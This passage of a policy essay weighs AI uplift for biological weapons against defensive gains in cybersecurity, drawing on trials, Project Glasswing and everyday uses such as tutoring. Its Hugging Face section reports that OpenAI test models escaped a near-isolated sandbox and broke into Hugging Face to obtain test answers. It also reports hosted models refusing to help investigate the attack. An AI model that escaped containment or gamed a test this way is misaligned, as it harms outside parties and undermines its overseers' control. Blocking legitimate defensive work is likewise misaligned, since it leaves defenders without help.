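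They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift, but in early November they still described such trials as future work. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026. One of the first trial's authors says in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author would like to see trials like this twice a year. Even then, each result would describe models that people had already been using for months, and by that time it would be too late to add safeguards to any with open weights.

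### Seven steps in a row

Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, uses the chain of seven steps to argue that help with only some of the steps in making a biological weapon is of little use. The table shows how different kinds of help would change the chance of completing all seven.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| All seven at 50% | 0.8% |
| One at 80%, six at 50% | 1.3% |
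| Six at 80%, one at 50% | 13% |
| All seven at 80% | 21% |
| Six at 80%, one at 1% | 0.3% |

The calculation is reassuring if AI helps only with planning, as Olvera thinks it mostly does, but alarming if AI helps moderately with every step, because the chance of finishing then rises 27-fold. The last row shows how much protection a single very hard step can give, however much AI helps with the other six.

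The calculation assumes one try at each step. Somebody who can try each step three times, with a 50 per cent chance per try, gets through a step 87.5 per cent of the time and finishes all seven 39 per cent of the time, without AI. But retrying only helps people who know that a step has failed. Olvera stresses that testing a biological material is slow and risky, and that someone who skips it may discover the fault three steps later. Active Site's participants could retry for eight weeks, and staff measured their samples for them, yet about 94 per cent didn't finish. A model that recognises failures might therefore help an attacker more than one that writes better instructions. That is worrying because UK AISI also found that the best models are up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

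Gains on individual steps also don't multiply neatly in practice. If AI made each of three separate tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be nearly three times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made completing their three core tasks only 1.3 times as likely. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the models' bad advice about DNA probably held people back at a required step.

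### Is skill with the hands a barrier?

People on both sides of this question talk about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions don't fully convey. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so finding them isn't the hard part. Biologists learn like plumbers or surgeons, by watching someone skilled and then failing many times under supervision. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on the angle, the speed and the thickness of the liquid, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Equipment also breaks, and someone working in secret can't easily call a technician.

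In October 2026, SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak disputed this kind of argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, objecting that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn to use a pipette and keep things sterile in days with a supervisor, or in weeks without one. Learning to follow a protocol in the right order and recognise common faults takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a fault that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but say the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

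Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn those skills, citing the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly genetic engineering competition. But nearly all of these people had teachers, so the figures are weak evidence of what someone could learn alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence, and it partly supports SecureBio. The researchers had expected novices to struggle to keep cells alive, because this depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye. More than half of the people without AI still managed it without a teacher.

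Whether a weapon also requires judgement that takes years to develop is still disputed. Jia and colleagues can hardly publish a detailed case that it doesn't, because the details could help someone build one. Olvera says that stabilising, testing and deploying an agent all bring problems that no protocol covers. The failure of Aum Shinrikyo, which had a member trained in virology, fits that view, but it was one group working thirty years before today's models. The steps also vary by organism, so each side may be right about a different weapon.

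Machines could do some of the manual work that takes people years of practice. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The researchers showed the model any error messages, and it corrected its mistakes. All three runs on a real robot then produced the right DNA. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight models on designing DNA segments and operating a benchtop machine that makes them. Performance varied, but every model produced biologically sensible designs in some attempts. These tests covered only single steps, and someone working alone would still need the machines.

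### Doubling or tripling

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, according to Anthropic's measurements, the models of mid-2025 might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He was probably referring to trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies of uplift, lists improvements of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. A higher score for a plan also doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of carrying it out.

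In the same comparison, studies of older models mostly found no significant uplift. Neither a 2024 study with 15 teams nor Anthropic's own test of Claude 3 with 30 experts found any. Two early laboratory trials had eight and ten participants, too few to be conclusive. Studies of later models found larger effects, as we would expect if the models were improving, but the studies differ too much to establish a trend.

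If AI doubled or tripled the success rate in the invented example, instead of multiplying it by ten, the chance of a successful attack within ten years would rise from 1 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent, rather than to 9.5 per cent. The increase could be larger with current models, because Amodei was describing models that are now several generations old.

A given uplift in a trial also need not mean an equal rise in the danger outside it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. One reason for the smaller figure may be that people other than novices could also cause an outbreak, for example through a laboratory accident.

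### Models that write DNA

Chatbots learn mostly from text, while biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and produce new ones. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, had helped compose complete working genomes. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, 16 of the designs became bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and killed *E. coli*.

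Biological AI models affect how dangerous a weapon could be more than how many people could make one. A better genetic sequence is no use to someone who can't keep cells alive, so the people who would gain are those who already have a laboratory and know how to use it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that training models on data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. The researchers also said that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments.

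Olvera doubts that design alone is much help. A combination of properties that looks workable on a computer may be impossible in a living organism, and only long testing can show whether it is. The objection is strong for now, because most of the data a model would need to predict the answer don't exist. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, described the spring's improvements in biological tools as steady and incremental.

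Teran also noted that coding agents were making computational biology easier, and this may matter more for people with less training. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a general-purpose agent can help someone choose a specialised tool, run it and interpret the results. The agent can therefore reduce the expertise needed to use existing tools without advancing biology itself. Biological models can also be fairly small, since good data can make up for a lack of computing power. Zuckerberg's argument that defenders will have more computers is therefore weaker here than it is for general-purpose AI.

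### Beginners, biologists and teams

The best evidence suggests that AI helps a beginner working alone a lot with desk work and modestly with lab work. The lab result is probably out of date, and nobody has published a trial large enough to show by how much. It also doesn't show that beginners are harmless, since nine of the 153 in the trial completed the core tasks in eight weeks, five of them without AI. But those tasks didn't include obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, combining the steps into one project, or any of the work of turning a virus into a weapon.

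People with some training may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that a university-level grounding in biology helps people to ask precise questions and judge the answers, while experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in what they know. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trained biologist has a 90 per cent chance at five of the seven steps and a 20 per cent chance at the other two, which lie outside his field. His chance of completing all seven is 2.4 per cent, and it rises to 21 per cent if AI raises his chance at each weak step to 60 per cent. If a beginner with a 20 per cent chance at every step gets the same help with the same two steps, his chance of finishing rises from about 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. The same ninefold increase makes the biologist dangerous but leaves the beginner almost certain to fail.

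Tests on real biologists are less dramatic. Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped people with doctorates work much faster and write better protocols for complex virology than they could with the internet alone. But Hindustan Times reports that every protocol contained critical errors that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas. When Anthropic asked experts to plan a catastrophic biological agent with Mythos, one evaluator found steps "which would actually guarantee failure". These were plans on paper, and a competent biologist might find and correct some of the errors in the lab. Torres says the field still lacks good data on whether experienced laboratory workers or skilled AI users gain most.

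A team can give each step to the member who is best at it, so it is less likely than a person working alone to fail at one of them. It can also pay for equipment and keep know-how that no single member has. AI might replace a specialist the team couldn't recruit, and a smaller team has fewer people who could betray the plan. The published laboratory trials tested individual novices, not teams of experts. The METR post says that trials of expert teams are essential but will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

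Bettelheim and Owens report a September 2026 survey of more than 100 security experts, in which 70 per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The experts thought the chief threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Laboratory evidence doesn't yet support this for individuals with no training, and there is hardly any public evidence either way for a small state or an organised group with a few biologists.

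## In computer security, has AI helped attackers or defenders more?

Nobody has yet carried out the kind of biological attack that matters most in this dispute, so there is little evidence on whether well-equipped defenders could contain one. Computer security is a better test of the protection claim, because attackers and defenders both use AI widely and leave records of what happened. AI is also well suited to computer security work. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, while a biological weapon requires a laboratory. Developers already train models to write code for commercial reasons, and a model that understands code well can find mistakes in it.

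So far AI has helped both sides. Defenders who control their own software and can fix it quickly seem to have gained the most, while organisations that install security fixes late have probably become less safe.

### One flaw and two clocks

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or break in through it, and the search is the same either way. The outcome depends on who finds the flaw first, how fast somebody writes a repair (a patch) and how fast everyone else installs it.

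Suppose a company finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use and publishes a patch. Attackers compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then start building an attack. Murphy and Stone cite research from 2017 in which turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average, so suppose the attack is ready on day 21. A hospital that installs the patch on day 30 is exposed for nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the same hospital is exposed for 29 days. Even if it halves its time to 15 days, it is exposed for 14, which is longer than before AI, and it would have to install the patch within a day to be safe.

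The time the company took to write the patch doesn't matter in this example, because no attacker knew about the flaw beforehand. When an attacker does know, users are exposed before the patch is released. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that a group of suspected Chinese spies exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before the manufacturer released a fix.

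AI can shorten every stage, but probably not equally. Building an attack mostly involves reading and writing code. Installing a patch can involve checking that it won't break machines a hospital is using, then restarting them.

### When more effort helps the defence

Giving both sides the same AI is a bit like doubling both their budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to security when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model a system contains $N$ flaws, of which the attacker finds $A$ and the defender finds $D$, each at random. The defender misses any given flaw with probability $1 - D/N$, so the expected number that only the attacker knows about is

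$$S = A\left(1-\frac{D}{N}\right)$$

as long as neither side has found everything. Security researchers call these flaws zero days.

In a system with ten flaws, equal increases in effort help the attacker at first. If each side finds two flaws, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days, or flaws the defender has missed, and if each finds five, 2.5. The number then falls because the defender leaves so few flaws unfound, reaching 1.6 when each side finds eight and zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern for ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large enough one covers the whole border.

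This suggests that Zuckerberg could be right about the distant future, when AI has hardened every system, and still be wrong about next year. But the model treats a flaw as repaired as soon as the defender finds it. If defenders instead repair only half of the flaws they find, $D$ in the formula becomes $D/2$.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Left to the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Left to the attacker if they repair half |
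|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the last column, the attacker's total never falls. More searching helps him at every level because defenders are no longer limited by their ability to find flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear during the contest. They say the long run favours defenders only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers introduce them, and AI now helps programmers write far more code.

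In one of their refinements, the defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, because fewer of the attacker's discoveries are secret. AI may be making this overlap more common. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several flaws found by AI and then independently by another researcher. They responded by releasing fixes more often instead of saving them up. That was sensible, because an attacker with a similar model may well know about a flaw whose fix is waiting for the next release.

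### What the first defenders found

In April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown flaws and build attacks on them by itself. The company decided that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, so it gave the model to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the recipients.

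Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after the first month, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

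Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, which flagged 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. A repair took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

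Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by Anthropic, of which 217 (about 0.6 per cent) were marked as fixed. Since September, the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports weren't vulnerabilities.

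The figure of 217 makes the programme look worse than it was. It evidently leaves out flaws the partners fixed in their own products, since Mozilla alone fixed more than that in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic also says the figure misses some repairs because maintainers make them without a public notice. But even if the true number were ten times higher, more than nine in ten findings would still be unfixed.

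In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, though this makes its totals hard to check. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end. Completing an attack takes more than finding flaws, so Anthropic could be right to worry even if Schneier is right that Mythos is no better at finding them.

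Anthropic's update reports that companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is nearly ten times as many as VulnCheck counted in seven months of the more powerful model's work on open-source code. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. This figure may matter more for the argument about access than the better-known ones in the update, because the repairs seem to have depended more on having someone available to make them than on having the best model.

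### From fifty organisations to the public

On 2 June, about two months after the programme began, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced around 150 more partners in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many rivals to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, far more than the first 200 partners.

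The public got a version, Fable 5, a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it came out on 9 June with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The US government then ordered access to both models suspended, but companies were using Fable again by mid-July. The defenders' head start therefore lasted a little over two months for the first group and about a week for the second, although both groups kept the version with fewer restrictions.

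OpenAI took a similar approach. In August, Platformer reported that the company was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to selected defenders first and delaying a stronger model, Astra, which may have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's rules class as critical. OpenAI restricted even its staff's use of Astra until security improved. By December, a version of Astra was on general release. OpenAI's July account of its programme for defenders does not include a count of repairs, so it is hard to say how much defenders achieved with the extra time.

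### What attackers have done with it

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the American security think tank CNAS, concluded that AI had traditionally favoured defenders, mainly by letting them watch more systems and respond faster, but that newer models might give attackers the advantage. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

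Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), seems to have become more pessimistic during 2025. In May, in *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he thought that layered defences looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers, because an intruder who gets past one barrier still has to face the next. By December, in an article that CSET summarises in *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he was warning that AI-assisted hacking could break down this strategy. A human intruder who keeps meeting new barriers may give up and go elsewhere, but an AI agent can keep trying to get into many targets at once.

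Attackers have since handed more of their work to AI. In November 2026, researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant reported that AI agents were carrying out whole stages of real intrusions. Help Net Security says at least one operation no longer needed a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. The hospital example's assumption of 21 days is becoming optimistic.

That month CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already exploiting. One group had used the flaw to install a hidden program. AI had probably helped write the program, judging by the comments in its code. When details of a serious flaw in Java leaked before the agreed date, Java's developers published fixes the same afternoon. But Hackaday explains that users then had to replace Java everywhere it ran, including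 inside every packaged copy of an application.

### A flood of repairs

Microsoft released about 100 security fixes a month in 2025. In October 2026 it released more than 1,400, and Hackaday reports that the company credits AI for the increase. It released nearly 1,100 more in November, bringing the year's total to over 5,100.

There doesn't seem to have been a matching rise in the flaws that attackers exploit, which we might expect if they were benefiting equally. By mid-November, about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws that researchers catalogued in 2026, or about one in 475, were on CISA's list of flaws known to be under attack. Only 26 Microsoft flaws had reached the list by October. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic.

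This is the best evidence that AI has helped defenders more, but it has two weaknesses. CISA can list only the attacks that somebody notices. Also, the number of flaws is a poor guide to the number of victims, because one flaw can expose many victims. In November an attacker used one flaw in a service for testing web pages to plant malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN.

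Losses would be a better measure. Lohn cites estimates that cyberattacks cost trillions of dollars a year, on top of the hundreds of billions that organisations spend on defence. Those estimates date from early 2025 or before, and they don't separate the damage AI caused from the damage it prevented. Losses could also fall because of better backups, or rise because more of the economy had moved online. So there is good evidence about how AI affects the number of known flaws, but very little about how it affects total harm.

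### The dentist who never updates

Murphy and Stone think that averages hide the organisations most at risk, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". These run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. A British government survey found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. It also found that 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year.

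Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and had richer targets. Suppose breaking into a dental practice takes $5,000 of a hacker's time, and one practice in ten pays a $20,000 ransom. The hacker would collect an average of $2,000 per attempt, so he leaves dentists alone. If AI reduces the cost of an attempt to $500, every dentist in the country becomes worth attacking, even though none has become richer or more careless. Murphy and Stone expect many such organisations to spend more on security only after an attack hurts them.

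Large organisations may notice much less change. A Lawfare article argues that AI automation helps attackers least at the top end, where states attack rich, well-defended targets. Defensive AI also tends to work better with more data, and large networks produce a lot of it. If both arguments are right, AI is widening the gap between organisations that were already safe and those that weren't.

Lohn's longer study, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists 44 effects he expects AI to have but does not combine them into a single answer. Several favour defenders, who decide how their own systems are laid out and so can slow down suspicious connections or require a person to approve the deletion of important files. Defenders can also run a large model on their own servers, while intruders have to keep their activity small enough to avoid setting off alarms.

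On the other side, Lohn observes that defenders need reliability more than attackers do. An attacker whose idea fails can usually try another, but a faulty patch can shut down the hospital it was meant to protect. Now that patches can be produced faster, defenders face a harder choice between speed and reliability. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets some customers install patches written by AI before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Those customers have judged that a late patch is more dangerous than a faulty one, which may be true given how quickly attackers use patches to develop attacks.

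Wide access to AI does little directly for a small business such as a dentist's office. The dentist can already buy a capable model, but he has nobody to run it on his computers and act on what it finds. He benefits mainly through suppliers such as Microsoft or Apple, when they use AI to find a flaw and his computers install the patch automatically. Automatic updates probably do more to spread the benefits of defensive AI than giving every small business access to a powerful model.

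### Did open models save Hugging Face?

Zuckerberg's August essay for Meta cites Hugging Face as evidence that open models protect people. He says the company relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face had suffered a break-in the month before the essay.

The attacker was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI (2026) explains that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The company had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and was running them in an environment with almost no connection to the outside. The models found an unknown flaw in the one program that provided a connection, and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get those answers.

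No human attacker was involved, so this wasn't misuse. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* summarises Bloomberg's reporting that the work took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the defence. The company's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort real alarms from noise, detected the intrusion. Staff then needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

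Zuckerberg is right that an open model helped, but he seems to be wrong about how. Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack. It also says it fixed the flaws that let the agent in, but it does not say that a model wrote the fixes.

The episode still supports part of his case. Safeguards stopped Hugging Face from using the best hosted models in the middle of an emergency, while the attacking models' safeguards had been turned down. An open model also let Hugging Face keep stolen passwords and other sensitive data on its own machines, which no hosted service can fully match. But OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for defenders, and a company that had joined beforehand might not have needed an open model to avoid the refusals. Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to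 choose a model they can run themselves and have it ready before they need it.

The incident also suggests that withholding a model does not make it safe. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and keeping it from the public did not protect Hugging Face from it.

### What biology lacks

Even the good news from computer security is hard to apply to a pandemic, mainly because a defender who finds a biological weakness can't quickly remove it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw that both sides know about is no use to the attacker, because the defender can remove it. A virologist who discovers how a virus could evade the human immune system can't change the immune systems of eight billion people. Until there is a vaccine or a drug, the discovery may be more useful to an attacker than to everybody else. More searching by both sides could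 then leave people less safe for a long time, as in the last column of the table.

Software fixes also reach people much faster than vaccines do. In October 2026, a researcher showed that a company in India had generated some of its secret keys so badly that anyone could work them out and use them to impersonate websites. Chrome blocked the keys within two hours of the report, and Mozilla blocked them in under three. The first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic code, and many people then waited another year to get vaccinated or refused.

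Software defenders can also practise. A bank can quickly attack a copy of its own network a thousand times and repair whatever breaks, while health authorities can rehearse their response to an epidemic but can't release a dangerous virus to test it. Lohn suggests going further and making important digital systems provably secure, so that no attacker could break them however capable the attacker's AI was, but human bodies can't be protected this way.

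Victims of most cyberattacks lose money, data or time. Some attacks can kill people, for instance when a hospital loses its systems during emergencies, but any one attack has killed far fewer people than an epidemic. Hugging Face could wipe and rebuild its compromised machines and change its passwords. The security industry could learn from the failure, much as LeCun's engineers learned from failed jet engines.

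Biology is safer than computer security in one respect, because a would-be hacker with a good model has nearly everything he needs, while someone planning a biological attack still has to complete the laboratory work.

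## What do ordinary users gain, and what do ordinary criminals gain?

Most people use AI for everyday tasks, such as tidying up a letter or explaining fractions. This use is the best test of the compensation claim, that the good most users do outweighs the harm a few do, because it is already happening and we can assess it without guessing about epidemics. In dollar terms, Americans seem to gain far more from AI than criminals steal from them with it. But some of the worst harms can't sensibly be priced, and they often fall on people who don't share in the benefits.

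### What a billion people type

In 2025 OpenAI and a Harvard economist classified a random sample of 1.58 million ChatGPT messages. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, 28.3 per cent of use was for practical guidance, 28.1 per cent for writing and 21.3 per cent for finding information. About one message in ten was tutoring, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Gizmodo reports that the share of use that was for work fell from 47 to 27 per cent in the year to June 2025. Newer figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) run to September 2026. They leave out company accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, so they probably understate business and technical use.

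These studies can't show how much of the use is abusive, because they classify what a message asks for rather than why. OpenAI separates asking (the user wants information), doing (the user wants ChatGPT to produce something) and expressing (the user shares a view or a feeling). A request for forty letters in a bank's name would be classified as doing, with writing as its topic, whether it came from a fraudster or an honest employee of the bank.

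In an October 2025 report on malicious use, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. That is encouraging, but it compares numbers of uses rather than amounts of harm. Somebody who asks about a suspicious text message protects one person, while a fraudster can send one good letter to 10,000 people. ChatGPT users also sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so even if only one in 10,000 had been abusive, there would have been 250,000 abusive messages a day.

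Developers probably detect only a small part of the abuse. They see the request but not what the user does with the answer, and a polite letter about an overdue payment looks the same whoever sends it. A careful criminal can split a job between several accounts or companies, or use an open-weight model. The number of cases found also depends on how hard a company looks, so one that doubled its team of investigators would seem to have more criminals among its users. Developers also flag innocent users, as when Anthropic's biology filter mostly stopped patients and students. For fraud, though, missed cases probably far outnumber false alarms.

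### Help at work and at the doctor's

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) ran one of the first randomised trials of chatbots at work, and its results are still among the most favourable. They gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent better, with the weaker writers improving most.

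Most jobs are done for somebody else, who may not gain when AI saves the worker time. KVIA's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (2026) describes a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Researchers gave about half the teachers, chosen at random, an assistant based on ChatGPT, which they used for ten weeks, mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their pupils found classes less enjoyable and less interesting than other pupils did. Average marks on outside exams didn't change, but marks fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting poor results before the trial. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that good teachers revise what the AI produces and weak ones hand it out unchanged, but he had no observers in the classrooms to check this. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI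 tools, so the trial tested one assistant rather than AI in general.

The evidence on health also depends on who is using the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI system that checked their notes and warned them of likely mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study, in which OpenAI took part, found no clear difference in how patients recovered.

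Patients who consult a model on their own have done less well. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The model users left out symptoms or didn't pick the right suggestion from several. The novices in the virology tests had the same difficulty, though they did better than novices who had only the internet. The models in Bean's trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking the right questions.

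### Three tutors

Teaching has the best evidence, because schools give exams anyway. Three large trials in 2026 came out quite differently.

The first took place in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how the researchers randomly chose half of 48 mathematics classes to spend half their lessons with Google's Gemini for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs, and their teachers planned each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations over the others. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. A gain of this size moves a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile.)

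Google and Fab AI equate this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, a very large gain for eight weeks. The comparison implies that a normal year of school in a poor country adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, so it reflects how little children learn in a normal year as much as how much they learned from Gemini. The 95 per cent range is also wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the exams without knowing who had used it.

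The second trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. It involved pupils who were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen year groups, these pupils practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, which is about what other studies suggest the same website would achieve without an AI tutor.

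The pupils hardly used the tutor. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Some pupils asked for jokes, or for an essay on the history of pizza. But the programme cost only about $15 per pupil a year. Intensive human tutoring adds about 0.3 standard deviations and costs several thousand dollars. At $3,000 a pupil, it would produce less than a fortieth as much learning per dollar as the Tennessee programme, even if the website deserves all the credit for the programme's gains.

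In the third trial, students with access to AI got lower grades. Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to teach with or without a study assistant built on an OpenAI model. Among students taking the same courses, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where the assistant was available, a difference that Playtech's *AI la facultate* gives as 4.12 points out of 100. Nearly three-quarters of the requests were for direct answers, explanations or solutions, and fewer than one in a hundred were for comments on the student's own work.

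However, only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and 40 per cent of those used it just once. If the whole drop came from the students who used it, they would have lost 28 points on average, which is very hard to believe, so something else must explain much of the difference. The assistant may also have affected students who didn't use it. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports signs that its introduction reduced visits to office hours and meetings with instructors and classmates. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 30 instructors and some grade more harshly than others. Across the full sample, including courses with no direct comparison, the drop was 2.88 points and not statistically significant. The trial is a good reason not to give every student a chatbot without guidance, but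 it is weak evidence that using one makes people learn less.

A fourth trial makes this reading more likely. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly chose which classes got them first. The study covered 7,200 students. Some instructors built tutors that questioned students before helping them, and others built simulated companies or clients for students to interview. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, where students could not use AI. Instructors who volunteer for such a study are probably more enthusiastic than most, so a university that required all its instructors to do the same might see smaller gains.

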